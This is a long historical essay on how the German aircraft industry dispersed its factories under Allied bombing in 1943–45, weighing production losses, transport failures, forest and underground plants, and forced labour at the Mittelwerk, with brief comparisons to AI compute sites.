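The official history estimates that the February raids delayed aircraft production by about two months in all. The smaller, more scattered raids of August and October 1943 had delayed it by three. The February raids were heavier but did less harm, partly because machine tools survived in buildings that looked wrecked from the air, and partly because some of the work had already moved elsewhere.

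### From 27 plants to 729

Karl-Otto Saur, who ran the Fighter Staff, told his interrogators that he had planned to split the 27 main aircraft plants among 729 small ones, an average of 27 sites for each original plant. By the end of the war the firms had moved into about 300, or 11 for each. The figure of 729 comes from Saur, who was not always reliable. The Survey found that the records did not support his claim to have cut the number of aircraft models in production from 45 to nine.

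Gilbert, who worked on the Survey's study of the aircraft industry, gives a different account in his May 1946 article. He writes that 27 plants dispersed to 329 places, all in March and April 1944. His total is close to the roughly 300 places that the Survey counted at the end of the war. If both totals are right, the firms did most of the dispersing in those two months and then almost stopped, having reached well under half of Saur's target. One of the two figures, 329 or 729, may also be a mistake for the other.

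Engine makers started with more plants and divided each into fewer sites. Between April and August 1944 they spread about 51 plants, some of them created by earlier moves, over 249 locations, or about five each. Building engines takes many precision machine tools and elaborate test stands, which a firm cannot set up in just any shed. Most of the tools were still available to move. Dr Werner, the head of the engine industry's committee, reported in September 1944 that bombing had destroyed only about 5 percent of them.

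The firms had to find new premises themselves, guided by the Air Ministry's plan of 1942. This was fairly easy after February, when fighters had such high priority that the authorities could commandeer space for them. Companies took over textile mills, tram depots and other buildings, from a few miles to several hundred miles away. They ran the new sites as branches rather than subcontractors, and the ministry ordered the existing workers, German and foreign, to move with the machines. This kept experienced teams together and saved months of training.

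Airframe work was suited to dispersal because German firms already built their aircraft in large sections that were joined only at the end. A wing shop needed floor space, hand tools and jigs, which are rigid frames that hold the pieces of a wing in position while workers join them. The usual German jig was a steel frame with bolted-on fittings that was not set permanently in the floor, so workers could unbolt it, move it by train and set it up elsewhere. One plant 40 miles from Kassel made FW 190 wing panels in this way and was never attacked.

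### Why output rose while the factories were moving

Germany built 11,776 aircraft in 1941, 15,556 in 1942, 25,527 in 1943 and 39,807 in 1944. Output rose 64 percent in 1943 and 56 percent in 1944, so the growth had begun well before anyone ordered the industry to disperse. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010), in *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, argue from company records that the industry's growth was much more continuous than older accounts describe. Monthly output still more than doubled between February and July 1944. Smaller aircraft explain only a little of that increase, because the total weight of airframes nearly doubled too.

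The largest reason was the spare capacity in plants that worked only one shift a day. In principle, the Allies could have destroyed half the floor space, and the other half could have built just as many aircraft by working two shifts. The Survey thought that the plants Germany already had in 1941 could, if left alone, have produced as much as the whole industry did in its best months of 1944. The heavy presses that shaped metal parts were an exception, because some had worked several shifts long before the rest of the industry and there were few to spare.

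The Fighter Staff used this slack by lengthening the working week from 50 or 60 hours to 72, and between March and September 1944 all plants worked seven days a week. Employees on the longest hours got three times the usual meat ration and some cognac, cigarettes and chocolate. Managers who fell behind risked arrest, and Saur's staff threatened some of them with Dachau.

Because several companies built each of the main fighters, losing one plant did not stop production of a model. Messerschmitt, Erla and the Wiener Neustadt works near Vienna all built the Me 109, and Focke-Wulf, Arado, Fieseler and AGO all built the FW 190. These plants set their tools by shared master jigs, so they could exchange wings or tails, as in the Posen case, and equip a new branch with matching tooling.

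Before moving a workshop, a firm usually ran extra shifts there to stock up on parts so that assembly could continue during the move. In a few cases it had enough spare machines to start the new site while the old one was still working. Engine makers also tried to keep a month's supply of finished engines in reserve, which carried most types through the move, though some ran short. A firm without spare capacity could not have done any of this and would have lost production as soon as it began moving machines.

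The last reason is that an aircraft took many months to get from the metal order to completion, so the output of spring 1944 reflected decisions made in August and October 1943, when the Air Ministry adopted much bigger fighter programmes. In December Hitler had the planned peak for single-engine fighters cut from 4,150 a month to 2,933 to make room for a four-engine bomber. The cut made no real difference to output in the first half of 1944, because the materials were already in the factories.

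The raids of late 1943 had mostly hit final assembly, so parts piled up in the earlier stages of production. When the Fighter Staff had those parts assembled in March and April, aircraft output rose quickly. Some of this rise came at the expense of later months, because the staff moved workers from the early stages of production to the final ones to make its results look good. It also held back spare parts to build into new aircraft. Output was still below plan from late 1943 onwards because of both bombing and dispersal.

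The Americans also concentrated on airframe plants, the part of the industry that could most easily recover. About 60 percent of the tonnage the Eighth Air Force dropped on the aircraft industry fell on these plants and 20 percent on engine plants. Göring told his interrogators that attacks on engine factories would have crippled the air force much sooner. Speer said that if the Americans had begun with the engine plants, "we would have been finished." Werner, who was closer to the subject than either of them, agreed that engines were the better target but doubted that the usual 500-pound bombs could have wrecked the concrete buildings that housed much of the work. American commanders wanted to reduce the number of fighters that would meet the invasion in June, and destroying finished aircraft did that faster than destroying engines. The engine firms did not start their main dispersal until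 April and did not finish it until August, so for several months their work was much more concentrated than the airframe makers'.

### What Allied intelligence missed

A joint British and American group, the Jockey Committee, met every week to list the aircraft factories the bombers should attack. For each target it had a folder with the location, the work done in each building, and estimates of output. It knew the big plants well, and captured Germans expressed amazement at how much it knew. Its estimates of production were another matter, as the monthly averages compiled by the Survey make clear:

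| Period | All aircraft, Allied estimate | All aircraft, actual | Single-engine fighters, Allied estimate | Single-engine fighters, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1942 | 1,880 | 1,341 | 435 | 434 |
| First half of 1943 | 2,030 | 1,985 | 595 | 753 |
| Second half of 1943 | 2,115 | 2,172 | 645 | 851 |
| First half of 1944 | 1,870 | 2,811 | 655 | 1,581 |

German output rose by almost a third in the first half of 1944, but the analysts thought it had fallen by about a tenth. Nearly all of their error was in single-engine fighters, the type that the October 1943 programme had expanded most.

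The Survey also compares the Allied prediction for all of 1944, 22,440 aircraft, with the 39,807 that the Luftwaffe received. The prediction is exactly twelve times the monthly estimate of 1,870 for the first half of the year, so somebody seems to have carried that estimate forward. The gap of more than 17,000 aircraft is therefore largely the same mistake repeated, and not separate evidence that intelligence failed in the autumn.

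Dispersal was only part of the cause. The Survey considered Allied knowledge of the plants reasonably good until a month or two after the February order, and that time includes most of the period in the last row of the table. The analysts knew where most of the big factories were, but they overestimated the bomb damage to them. The Survey's teams later inspected the airframe plants and rated more than 60 percent of the estimates of machinery damage as poor. At Messerschmitt, though, dispersal misled the analysts directly, because the damage reports contained no details of the work the firm had been moving out since the previous summer.

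These errors affected the bombing because the Jockey Committee relied largely on the damage reports when it took plants off the list, so a factory that looked destroyed could be left to recover. The official history says the Americans often failed to schedule a return raid that might have completed the destruction. By the Survey's count, 77 of 130 aircraft targets received only one or two attacks in the whole campaign.

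After the summer of 1944 the sites became hard to find. Allied intelligence could seldom trace more than the main outlines of any firm's network, and the Survey doubted that the Allies knew enough to support another large campaign against the industry. Low-level photography would have found more of the workshops, but German fighters and anti-aircraft guns usually made it too dangerous. The bombers kept attacking aircraft plants, and dropped 8,442 tons on them in August, but mostly as secondary targets or when they could not reach their original targets.

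Gilbert wondered whether the Allies would have invaded France on schedule if they had known how many fighters Germany was building. They might have hesitated, but the new aircraft added little to the force that met the invasion in June, because the Luftwaffe had by then lost too many experienced pilots to use them all.

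## What dispersal cost German aircraft production

Dispersal probably reduced German aircraft production by between a tenth and a fifth while the factories were scattered. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's figures work out to a loss of about 13 percent from July 1943 to December 1944. The Survey believed that Germany would have lost at least as much production if the factories had stayed where they were.

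When firms dispersed, they had to move machines and build new jigs, and they lost weeks of production. After this one-time disruption, the scattered plants needed more staff and transport and worked in shorter production runs for as long as they stayed apart. An AI developer that split up a cluster would similarly pay once for the new sites, and its training would then be slower.

### The cost of moving

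Junkers, one of the largest aircraft firms, said that dispersing its operations had cost about 50 million Reichsmarks. In the audits that Budraß and colleagues studied, one of its Ju 88 bombers cost about 140,000 Reichsmarks to build in 1942–43, so 50 million would have paid for about 360. Junkers also lost three months of engine production when it moved that work into the tunnels at Nordhausen in central Germany. That loss came from going underground, which was harder than moving into an empty textile mill.

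In February 1944 Kurt Tank of Focke-Wulf told a meeting at the Air Ministry that Allied attacks had forced his firm to spend about 3 million man-hours on jigs and other tooling. At 60 hours a week, that is a year's work for about 1,000 people, in a firm that employed 29,000 later that year. The figure includes replacements for bombed tooling, but it excludes most of what the firm spent on that spring's moves, because Tank gave it at about the time of the general order to disperse. Bad planning also wasted tooling work, though less of it. Henschel, another aircraft firm, had spent 300,000 to 400,000 man-hours on tooling for a bomber programme before the government cancelled it.

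The shortage of toolmakers mattered more than the number of hours the work took. Few people could build jigs, and they were already busy replacing bombed ones when hundreds of new branch plants needed equipping at once. The government tried and failed to get toolmakers back from the armed forces. The Survey called the shortage a critical bottleneck and thought it partly explained why aircraft output missed its targets in the second half of 1944.

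The engine maker BMW fared worst. It lost about 400 engines to raids on its main plant at Allach, near Munich, in March 1943 and 200 in December. In June 1944 it began moving the work to a railway tunnel in Alsace. It finished in September, as the Allied armies were approaching, and then had to bring everything back to scattered sites around Munich, which took until November. The plant's monthly output of the BMW 801, the engine of the FW 190 fighter, fell from 1,000 in May to 445 in July and 310 in November. From June to December it made about 3,500 fewer engines than it would have at May's rate. The Survey attributed a loss of several thousand engines to the move, although it could not separate out the effect of a heavy raid in May.

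Other engine makers moved with much less trouble. Büssing, which built Daimler-Benz engines under licence, dispersed so successfully that raids in April and August 1944 made little difference to its output. A plant at Taucha, near Leipzig, lost about 800 engines after a raid in July but had dispersed and returned to its previous peak output by November. Daimler-Benz and Junkers had reserves, while the BMW 801 was often in short supply even before the move.

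A small supplier could also hold up the whole industry. The metal firm VDM moved from Hamburg to Marburg because of the bombing, and for several months aircraft makers were critically short of its feathering mechanisms, which turn a propeller's blades edge-on to the wind when an engine fails.

### The cost of running scattered plants

Karl Frydag, who headed the industry's airframe committee, estimated that dispersal required 20 percent more workers. The extra workers moved materials, inspected parts and chased late deliveries. If a firm needs 120 workers to build what 100 built before, output per worker falls by a sixth.

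Frydag also estimated that indirect workers, who do not build the aircraft themselves, had risen from a little over 40 percent of the workforce to a little over 50 percent. If a firm keeps 60 people building aircraft but increases its indirect workers from 40 to 60, its workforce grows by 20 percent. Frydag's two estimates are therefore consistent, but they are not independent evidence because he made both.

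Air Ministry records offer a partial check on Frydag's 20 percent. In October 1944 about 54 percent of recorded airframe workers were indirect, and the same calculation gives about 30 percent more workers. But cancelled programmes probably inflated that share. At Erla, which had dispersed widely, 45 percent of workers were indirect, while at Henschel, whose bomber work the government had just cancelled, about two-thirds were. Frydag's 20 percent is therefore the safer figure. The industry employed about 425,000 people that month, so an extra 20 percent would mean that dispersal accounted for about 70,000 of them.

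The industry had been giving up some efficiency for protection since before the war. Frydag estimated that the Air Ministry's rule of putting production in several small buildings had made plants 20 to 25 percent less efficient than one large building would have been. If this estimate and his estimate of the loss from wartime dispersal were both right, a dispersed firm in 1944 produced about two-thirds as much per worker as it could have in a single building, or slightly less.

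Managers were harder to find than extra labourers. Gilbert wrote that moving machines, tools and workers was "not too difficult", but that spreading the supervisors so thinly created "an impossible situation". The army was also drafting experienced men. The Air Ministry's inspection office suddenly had several times as many plants to cover, so it let the firms' own inspectors approve parts on its behalf. Saur told the office to stop, and officially it did, but it had too few inspectors to manage any other way.

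Smaller plants also meant shorter production runs, which Milch considered a major reason for the industry's low efficiency. Every site needed its own stock of materials. If a designer altered a part, the change had to reach every workshop that made it, and the Survey concluded that firms could hardly make such changes efficiently after Saur's dispersal.

### How many aircraft Germany lost

Of the 18,000 aircraft that the Survey thought bombing had cost Germany between July 1943 and December 1944, it attributed about half to the destruction of airframe plants and the other half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. Germany built 53,000 aircraft in those months and would on this estimate have built 71,000 without any bombing, so dispersal cost it:

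9,000 ÷ (53,000 + 18,000) = 12.7 percent, or about 13 percent.

The even split is a rough judgement, and according to another chapter of the same report, dispersal may have reduced aircraft production more than direct bombing did. If dispersal accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the loss, it caused a loss of 10 to 15 percent of potential output.

An eighteen-month average also understates the loss from dispersal, because most firms did not disperse until after February 1944. Germany built about 36,000 aircraft from March to December 1944. If nearly all of the 9,000 aircraft lost to dispersal were lost in those ten months, the loss was 17 to 20 percent of what the industry could have built, depending on how much of the direct bomb damage fell in the same period. This is close to the sixth that Frydag's estimate implies, although the Survey's staff had interviewed Frydag and he may have influenced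 their estimate.

### Testing the estimate

The Survey's total is the gap between planned and actual output, and its planned figures came from a series of official programmes joined end to end. Frydag said that the industry could have met them if there had been no bombing. But the government changed its programmes so often that the loss depends heavily on which one an analyst uses. For July 1944, when Germany built 4,007 aircraft, the choices are:

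| Programme issued | Output planned for July 1944 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| October 1943 | 5,404 | 1,397 |
| December 1943 | 4,811 | 804 |
| July 1944 | 4,168 | 161 |

The October programme is the best guide to what Germany hoped to build before the worst raids, but Hitler cut it in December for reasons unrelated to bomb damage. By July the planners had already allowed for the bombing, so comparing output with the last programme misses most of the loss.

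In the autumn, by contrast, the plans were too high. The Survey called the programmes of July, September and December 1944 "fantasy" programmes because their increases were unrealistically steep. The July programme called for 6,650 aircraft in January 1945, and the industry delivered 3,179. Since the gap between plans and output was widest in these months, Germany probably could never have built a good part of the 18,000 missing aircraft. If it could not have built a third of them, dispersal's half of the remaining loss would be 6,000 aircraft, or 9 percent of a potential output of 65,000.

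The Survey also attributed the whole loss to wrecked airframe plants and dispersal, and none of it to raids on cities or other industries. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* that aircraft output stopped growing between July 1943 and March 1944 and that the RAF's bombing had halted the armaments boom. Output fell from 2,337 aircraft in July 1943 to 2,015 in January 1944, before most firms had dispersed. Some of the loss that the Survey attributed to dispersal may therefore have come from raids on the industry's suppliers. The Survey also counted production lost when the railways failed, which was a consequence of dispersal, but rail failures would have hurt concentrated factories too.

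The Survey's comparison with the United States is of limited use. American aircraft production was 20 to 40 percent more efficient than German production from 1941 to 1943 and about 110 percent more efficient in 1944. The Survey attributed the wider gap to a near doubling of American efficiency and a decline in German efficiency, caused mainly by bombing. That explanation does not fit the figures. If the Americans had started 30 percent ahead and nearly doubled their efficiency, they would have ended almost 150 percent ahead even if German efficiency had not changed. Most of the change must have come from American gains. German firms had also always used more labour than American firms, because it was cheap, and had few special-purpose machines.

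Counting aircraft can also mislead, because an Me 109 fighter's airframe weighed about 2,600 pounds and a Ju 88's about 12,000. By the Survey's rule of thumb, the cost of an airframe rises with its weight to the power of two-thirds, so one Ju 88 took about as much work as 2.8 Me 109s. A factory that switched from bombers to fighters could nearly triple its count without becoming any more productive. This matters a great deal for comparisons between 1942 and 1944, but it hardly affects the 13 percent, because single-engine fighters made up a similar share of the missing aircraft (63 percent) and of those built in the first half of 1944 (56 percent).

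### Whether productivity rose or fell

The Survey measured productivity as the weight of airframe each worker produced per day. This rose from about 1 pound in 1941 to 1.5 pounds in the summer of 1943, fell during the raids that followed, and recovered to 1.4 pounds in July 1944. By then the working week had grown from 50–60 hours to 72, so output per hour must have fallen by between a tenth and a third, depending on how long the earlier week was and whether the daily figure includes Sundays. Dispersal cannot account for all of this fall, since firms were also repairing bomb damage and training new and often unwilling workers.

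Economic historians have found a much more favourable trend in productivity. Budraß and colleagues calculated that value added per worker at seven aircraft firms rose by 17.3 percent a year in 1938 and 1939, by 9.2 percent in 1940, and by 3.7 percent in 1943. At Junkers and two other firms, the time needed to build a Ju 88 fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to about 15,000 in August 1941, and by 1943 Junkers needed only about 7,000. Budraß and colleagues dispute the view, which they associate with the historian Richard Overy, that Speer's reforms raised productivity after 1942 by cutting the number of aircraft types and making firms share their methods.

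Neither side of this dispute was measuring dispersal. The audits end between December 1942 and March 1944, depending on the firm, so the productivity growth they record came before most firms had moved. The exception is Henschel, whose own files run further into 1944 and show its productivity dropping. The drop has been attributed mainly to an order to switch to a different aircraft, which the government withdrew when the firm had almost finished preparing for it. The figures usually cited for the whole armaments industry extend later, with output per worker more than doubling between early 1942 and the middle of 1944 and then falling by 16 percent by November. But they are rough estimates and include weapons made in occupied countries.

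The historians' work shows that a firm can divide its work among many sites and become more productive. The Ju 88 programme had split production of the bomber among several companies since 1938, with some making wings and others fuselages or tails. In a later article, Budrass and colleagues identify outsourcing, along with learning from experience, as a main cause of the industry's productivity growth. Each company in the Ju 88 programme made the same few parts for years, which gave its sites longer production runs. In 1944, firms had only weeks to set up new sites, and they deliberately duplicated work so that a raid could not stop it, which made each site's production run shorter.

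The audits may also explain why the shortage of managers did so much harm. From 1939 to 1942 Junkers lost between a fifth and more than a third of its employees every year, and about 40 percent of its staff at the end of a typical year were new. Few workers could have stayed long enough to account for the gains. Budraß and colleagues concluded that it was managers who learned, by reorganising the work. Dispersal spread those managers over many more sites.

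### The quality of the aircraft

Dispersal made it harder to build aircraft well. Firms sometimes started work at new sites with untested tools or poor equipment for heat-treating metal, and some aluminium parts came out weaker than they should have been. Göring complained that landing-gear wheels from different sources did not always match. Inspectors found gaps between the sheets of aircraft skin, which added drag. The industry's committee sent American wing panels round the factories to show workers what a good finish looked like.

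The Survey found no conclusive evidence that these faults reduced performance by more than 5 to 10 percent, and it thought design improvements had made up for the loss. Tests of captured aircraft in England in 1945 also suggested that quality stayed sound up to the end of the war, though the aircraft that reached British testers intact may have been better than average. Dispersal probably delayed the Me 262 jet more than it harmed existing models. The Survey believed Messerschmitt would have solved the jet's design problems sooner in an established factory, with people who were used to working together.

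In *The Effects of Poor Quality Assurance during German Aviation Manufacturing*, Gallant (2018), a US Marine Corps aviator who had worked in quality assurance, takes a much harsher view. He argues that scattered factories, unskilled workers and slave labour left Germany with a fleet of unusable aircraft by 1945. His strongest example is a Heinkel plant at Budzyn in Poland, which used concentration-camp prisoners and did not produce one flyable aircraft in three years. He also uses the historian Daniel Uziel's research on Jewish slave workers, some of whom sabotaged what they built. This is good evidence about forced labour but much weaker evidence about dispersal, since firms used forced labour in their main plants too. His claim that the aircraft were unusable is also hard to reconcile with the tests in England.

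### What staying put would have cost

The Survey concluded that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had not dispersed. It gave no calculation, but a rough one is possible. According to Gilbert, German officials estimated that the raids of February 1944 cut scheduled output by half for about two and a half months, which amounts to 1.25 months of production. The American official history put the delay at about two months. By July Germany was building 4,000 aircraft a month, so another week of raids as damaging as February's would have reduced output by 5,000 to 8,000 aircraft. Two such weeks would have reduced it by more than the 9,000 aircraft whose loss the Survey attributed to dispersal.

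The Allies had the means to do this, having made 26 attacks on airframe and engine plants in the February week and 73 between March and May. Recovering a second time would also have been harder for concentrated factories, because they had already used most of their idle shifts the first time. But the Allies also wanted to bomb oil plants and prepare for the invasion, so they might have left the aircraft industry alone by June whether or not it dispersed. Even so, the Survey's judgement seems right for the spring and summer of 1944, while trains could still carry parts between sites.

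## Transport, forest factories and the move underground

By the autumn of 1944, German aircraft firms had scattered their production among workshops, and Allied intelligence could find few of them. But the workshops depended on trains, and bombers could find railway yards and bridges. Attacks on the railways from September onwards gradually cut the assembly plants off from their parts.

Aircraft firms were by then trying other kinds of shelter. Messerschmitt hid small wooden factories in forests, and the Allies never found any of them. Other firms moved into mines and tunnels, which cost far more and were often poor places to work. The largest underground factory, the Mittelwerk near Nordhausen, built V-2 rockets with concentration-camp labour, and more than 20,000 prisoners of its camp system died. In the last months of the war, the government was building giant concrete bunkers to bring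 production back together.

### How dispersal made the railways a target

In a big aircraft plant, workers moved a wing from one building to the next. After dispersal, the wing, the metal for it and the jigs that kept its shape accurate all travelled by train. The duplicate sources that protected firms against the loss of a workshop often relied on the same railways. In the earlier example of ten parts, each made at two low-risk sites, all ten parts were available more than 99 percent of the time. A 20 percent chance of the railway failing in any month would cut that to about 80 percent, and adding a third or fourth workshop for each part would not raise it. Fibre links between AI sites would be a similar shared weakness.

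According to McMorrow's *Air Power's Missed Opportunity* (2018), a US Naval War College paper, Erla's sites covered an area of about 100 miles by 100, and subcontractors supplied almost half of the parts and sub-assemblies. Messerschmitt had more than 50 small factories in nine districts, with about 200 miles between the northern and southern ones.

McMorrow argues that the factories had also become less able to cope with late trains. Until 1942 they kept parts on spare floor space. The reforms of the next two years gave that space over to production, and parts were supposed to arrive when the assembly line needed them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, however, found that dispersal had increased the industry's need for material, because each site had to keep its own stock. Both are probably right, since aluminium stocked at one workshop does not help an assembly plant waiting for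 tail sections from another.

The Reichsbahn, the German state railway, was in good condition. It had more lines and yards than it needed in peacetime and maintained them to a higher standard than most American railways did. But it had taken no important steps to prepare for air attack, and little could replace it. Rivers and canals carried between 21 and 26 percent of Germany's freight, and lorries carried less than 3 percent.

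### The transport campaign

Allied aircraft had attacked German railways only sporadically before September 1944. In September and October they bombed yards, bridges and lines all over western Germany and strafed trains. Wagon loadings fell from about 900,000 in the week ending 19 August to 700,000 in the last week of October, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the week ending 3 March 1945, after which nobody kept useful figures.

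The waterways failed even sooner. On 23 September bombers cut the Dortmund-Ems and Mittelland canals, which ended through traffic from the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, to the north coast and central Germany. By 14 October a bomb had set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne and blocked the Rhine.

Goods that travelled in less than a full trainload, such as components and semi-finished products, suffered first. Railwaymen had to sort these wagons into new trains at marshalling yards, which were among the main targets. Coal traffic held up better because a mine could fill a whole train. Dispersal had made aircraft firms dependent on the kind of freight that the railways were least able to move.

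A rough calculation suggests that the problem was delay, not a shortage of wagons. If the 4,000 or so aircraft Germany built in August 1944 had airframes averaging two tons, each ton filled a wagon because wings are bulky, and every part made five journeys, they would have needed 40,000 wagonloads. That was about 1 percent of the traffic that month, and would have been only about 4 percent of the much lower traffic in March 1945. The wagons existed but were stuck in blocked yards or behind broken bridges. Army traffic had top priority, yet the army sent couriers with its tank shipments so that they could get off a stranded train and report where it was.

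Coal was a slower and more general problem. At the beginning of 1944 the Reichsbahn's Essen division, which handled most of the Ruhr's coal, supplied 21,400 coal wagons a day. That fell to 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 by January 1945. In February the Allies almost completely isolated the Ruhr. The railways seized coal in transit to run their locomotives, but their stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to between four and five days' in February.

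Power stations also depended on coal. McMorrow calculates that coal generated about 80 percent of Germany's electricity and was the main source in 12 of its 14 power regions. The Allies never made the power system a target, partly because they believed that Germany could cover a loss in one region with electricity from another. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that this was wrong. Supply was precarious throughout the war, and secret German minutes recorded officials' fears that the Allies would find out. Destroying the 45 largest stations would have removed almost 40 percent of capacity. Scattering its workshops did not protect a firm against such an attack, because small workshops took their power from the same stations as large factories.

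Aircraft production declined more slowly than rail traffic. Germany built 3,155 aircraft in December 1944, about a fifth fewer than in August, while wagon loadings fell by almost two-fifths over the same months. The railways had little to do with the first part of the decline in aircraft output, which began after July, before the September raids, as Germany cut back on bombers and other types. Fighter output stayed high until October. The industry still delivered 3,179 aircraft in January 1945, so production probably collapsed in February and March. The Survey's summary report puts the virtual end of production, except of jets, earlier, in January, and attributes it to a lack of petrol.

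Its immediate cause was fairly clearly the failure of transport. Suppliers of propellers and landing gear had increased their output through the bombing and the moves of 1944, and their production fell seriously only when transport failed. Assembly plants that the bombers could hardly damage stopped because they had no engines, accessories or sub-assemblies. The same thing happened in other industries. Rheinmetall-Borsig, an arms manufacturer in Düsseldorf, had split one gun-machining shop among 24 sites, and American analysts concluded that broken transport reduced the output of guns and ammunition more than direct attacks on the factories did.

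It is harder to say how much of this was due to dispersal. Steel production in the Ruhr fell by 80 percent between June and December 1944, and aircraft production concentrated in a few big plants would also soon have run out of metal and power. Dispersal probably brought the stoppage forward by weeks or months, because components were the first freight to be held up. The Survey went further and wrote that dispersal had "defeated itself".

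McMorrow thinks the Allies should have attacked transport much earlier. American planners ranked it second in 1941, behind the German air force and its factories, but left it off their main target lists in 1943. His argument is convincing for the middle of 1944, when the aircraft industry had dispersed and the bomber force was large. But in 1943 most of the industry was still in big plants, and a few hundred bombers could not have kept a railway system with so much spare capacity out of action.

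The attackers also had trouble measuring their results. Photographs could show a cratered yard but not how much traffic still got through it, and commanders tended to judge by whether German troops were still reaching the front. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, after the German offensive in the Ardennes even the air commanders did not realise how close the German economy was to collapse.

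### Forest factories

Messerschmitt tried ordinary dispersal and underground work before deciding it would be quickest to build in the woods near its Augsburg plant. It put up more than a dozen small forest factories, mainly to make the Me 262 jet fighter.

The forest factory at Horgau, about seven miles west of Augsburg, had 21 wooden buildings, seven of them barracks for the workers. The roofs were green and the treetops met above them. The factory's 845 employees worked two shifts and built wing panels, noses and tail sections. Another forest plant nearby did the final assembly, and pilots used the adjoining Autobahn as a runway for test flights.

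The Allies did not discover the exact location of any forest factory, although from September 1944 jet aircraft were second only to oil on the Jockey Committee's target list. But photo interpreters noticed that the Germans were using the Autobahn as a runway, and Allied fighters destroyed many Me 262s that had left the factories and stood half hidden beside it.

At the Survey's request, Messerschmitt compared its forest factory at Gauting with an underground plant at Kematen:

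| | Gauting (forest) | Kematen (underground) |
|---|---|---|
| Working floor space | 60,000 sq ft, as planned | 27,000 sq ft of 45,000 planned |
| Other floor space | 100,000 sq ft, as planned | None of 41,600 sq ft planned |
| Construction time | 2 months, as planned | Unfinished after 10 months; 8 planned |
| Cost | 700,000 Reichsmarks | 4,076,000 Reichsmarks |
| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
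| Time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

Gauting cost about 12 Reichsmarks per square foot of working space and Kematen about 151, or 13 times as much. If Kematen had reached its planned size for the same money, it would still have cost nearly eight times as much per square foot as Gauting.

Kematen's advantage was that work continued during air raids. If each of Gauting's 1,200 workers lost 50 hours a month, at the usual German wage of about one mark an hour, the lost time was worth 60,000 Reichsmarks a month. Kematen cost almost 3.4 million Reichsmarks more to build, so avoiding that loss would have taken nearly five years to cover the difference. Fifty hours seems high, because the industry as a whole lost less than 5 percent of its working time to raids. The calculation leaves out the risk that bombs would destroy a forest factory, but none was destroyed that way.

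The Survey called forest factories in many ways Germany's most successful form of dispersal, but firms built only a few, all in the last months of the war. They suited light assembly but not the heavy machinery of an engine plant. The Me 262's engines, for example, came from the tunnels at Nordhausen. Forest factories also needed deliveries, like any other dispersed site.

### Mines and tunnels

When the government gave the general order to disperse in February 1944, it also set up an agency to find mines, railway tunnels and old fortifications that could hold factories. Manufacturers disliked the idea, but they were losing so much time to raids and alerts that many accepted it, and the government paid for the conversion.

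Conditions depended heavily on the site. Büssing moved part of its aircraft-engine work into a poorly ventilated salt mine, where damp corroded its precision tools. Some machines did not fit in the lift shaft, so workers had to take them apart. The salt mine that Junkers used at Tarthun, near Magdeburg, was dry and well ventilated, and the managers had no complaint about the working space. But the workshops lay 1,600 feet down and the lift was small, so the 2,400 employees had to go up and down in a continual stream.

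The best-documented of these plants is Goldfisch, the code name for a factory that Daimler-Benz set up in a gypsum mine at Neckarelz, near Heidelberg. The company received the order to move there in the spring of 1944. The mine had about 500,000 square feet of usable space, and the plan was for 7,000 people and 2,500 machine tools to make crankshafts, cylinder heads and connecting rods there. The finished parts would go to the main plant at Genshagen, south of Berlin and more than 250 miles away, for assembly into engines.

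The mine's entrance was about 100 feet up a hillside at the end of a primitive road. An SS organisation that moved industries underground was responsible for preparing the mine. The organisation had a railway spur built halfway up the hill, but the lift for the rest of the climb was not ready until the beginning of 1945. The entrance was too small for the flow of people and materials, so builders had to make a second. The planned barracks, storage sheds and underground power station were never finished, and the kitchen did not serve hot meals until January 1945.

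Damp damaged the machine tools. The managers left the tunnel entrances open to dry the air, and the unheated draughts made many workers ill. Loose rock fell in one tunnel, killing people and wrecking machines. The plant drew its electricity from the local network, which failed whenever bombs hit the local power stations. Precision work on engine parts became almost impossible.

Genshagen's monthly engine production fell from about 1,200 in July 1944, when bombers hit the plant, to 450 in August, and was still only 700 in December. The raid and the awkward link to Neckarelz each caused part of the loss, but the figures do not show how much.

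During the winter, attacks on the railways interrupted supplies of material to the mine. In the spring of 1945 low-flying aircraft attacked the nearby roads and railway lines so often that work stopped altogether. On 23 March heavy bombers attacked a railway bridge close by and damaged the plant's power cables, water supply and access road. The bombs that fell on the hill above the mine dislodged only a few rocks, but the plant depended on power, water and transport from outside.

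Daimler-Benz's managers said an underground factory needed at least its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly shop, as well as underground transport for workers and materials. Without these, they said, "working underground is a hopeless undertaking". This would have been a complete engine factory inside a mountain, much more than Neckarelz was meant to be.

### The Mittelwerk and its prisoners

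The Mittelwerk came closer to meeting those conditions than any other German plant. On the night of 17 August 1943 the RAF bombed Peenemünde, the rocket research centre on the Baltic coast, and Hitler's government decided to build V-2 rockets underground. It chose tunnels near Nordhausen that a state company had been digging since 1936 to store fuel.

Two parallel tunnels, each more than a mile long, ran through the hill under 140 to 200 feet of rock, with more than 40 cross-tunnels between them. Standard-gauge railway tracks entered the tunnels, so workers could load finished rockets out of sight. Ducts supplied temperature-controlled air. The working area reached about 1.2 million square feet, and Junkers took over a large part of it to make aircraft engines.

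The plant was still vulnerable because it took its electricity from two power stations about ten miles away, and the turbines and pumps for every V-2 came from a single factory at Jenbach in Austria, which Allied intelligence never identified. No bombs fell on the Mittelwerk itself, but the Survey estimated that bombing reduced V-weapon production by about 20 percent by interrupting supplies of sheet metal and deliveries of components.

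The Mittelwerk's general director, Georg Rickhey, estimated that the factory built 850 V-2s in December 1944, against a target of 900. Speer's ministry recorded 618, which fits the 600 to 700 a month that the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* gives for the period from September. The factory built about 6,000 V-2s in all.

Prisoners did most of the work. On 28 August 1943 the SS brought 107 men from the Buchenwald concentration camp to begin converting the tunnels, and by the end of January 1944 there were 12,682. Hans Kammler, the SS general in charge of construction, gave little priority to building barracks because it would have taken labour from the tunnels. Thousands of prisoners therefore slept underground, close to where others were blasting rock. They had little water, and halved oil drums served as toilets. Some did not see daylight for months. Registered deaths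 rose from five in September to 669 in January. By the beginning of April the toll was close to 6,000, counting 3,000 sick and dying prisoners whom the SS had sent to other camps.

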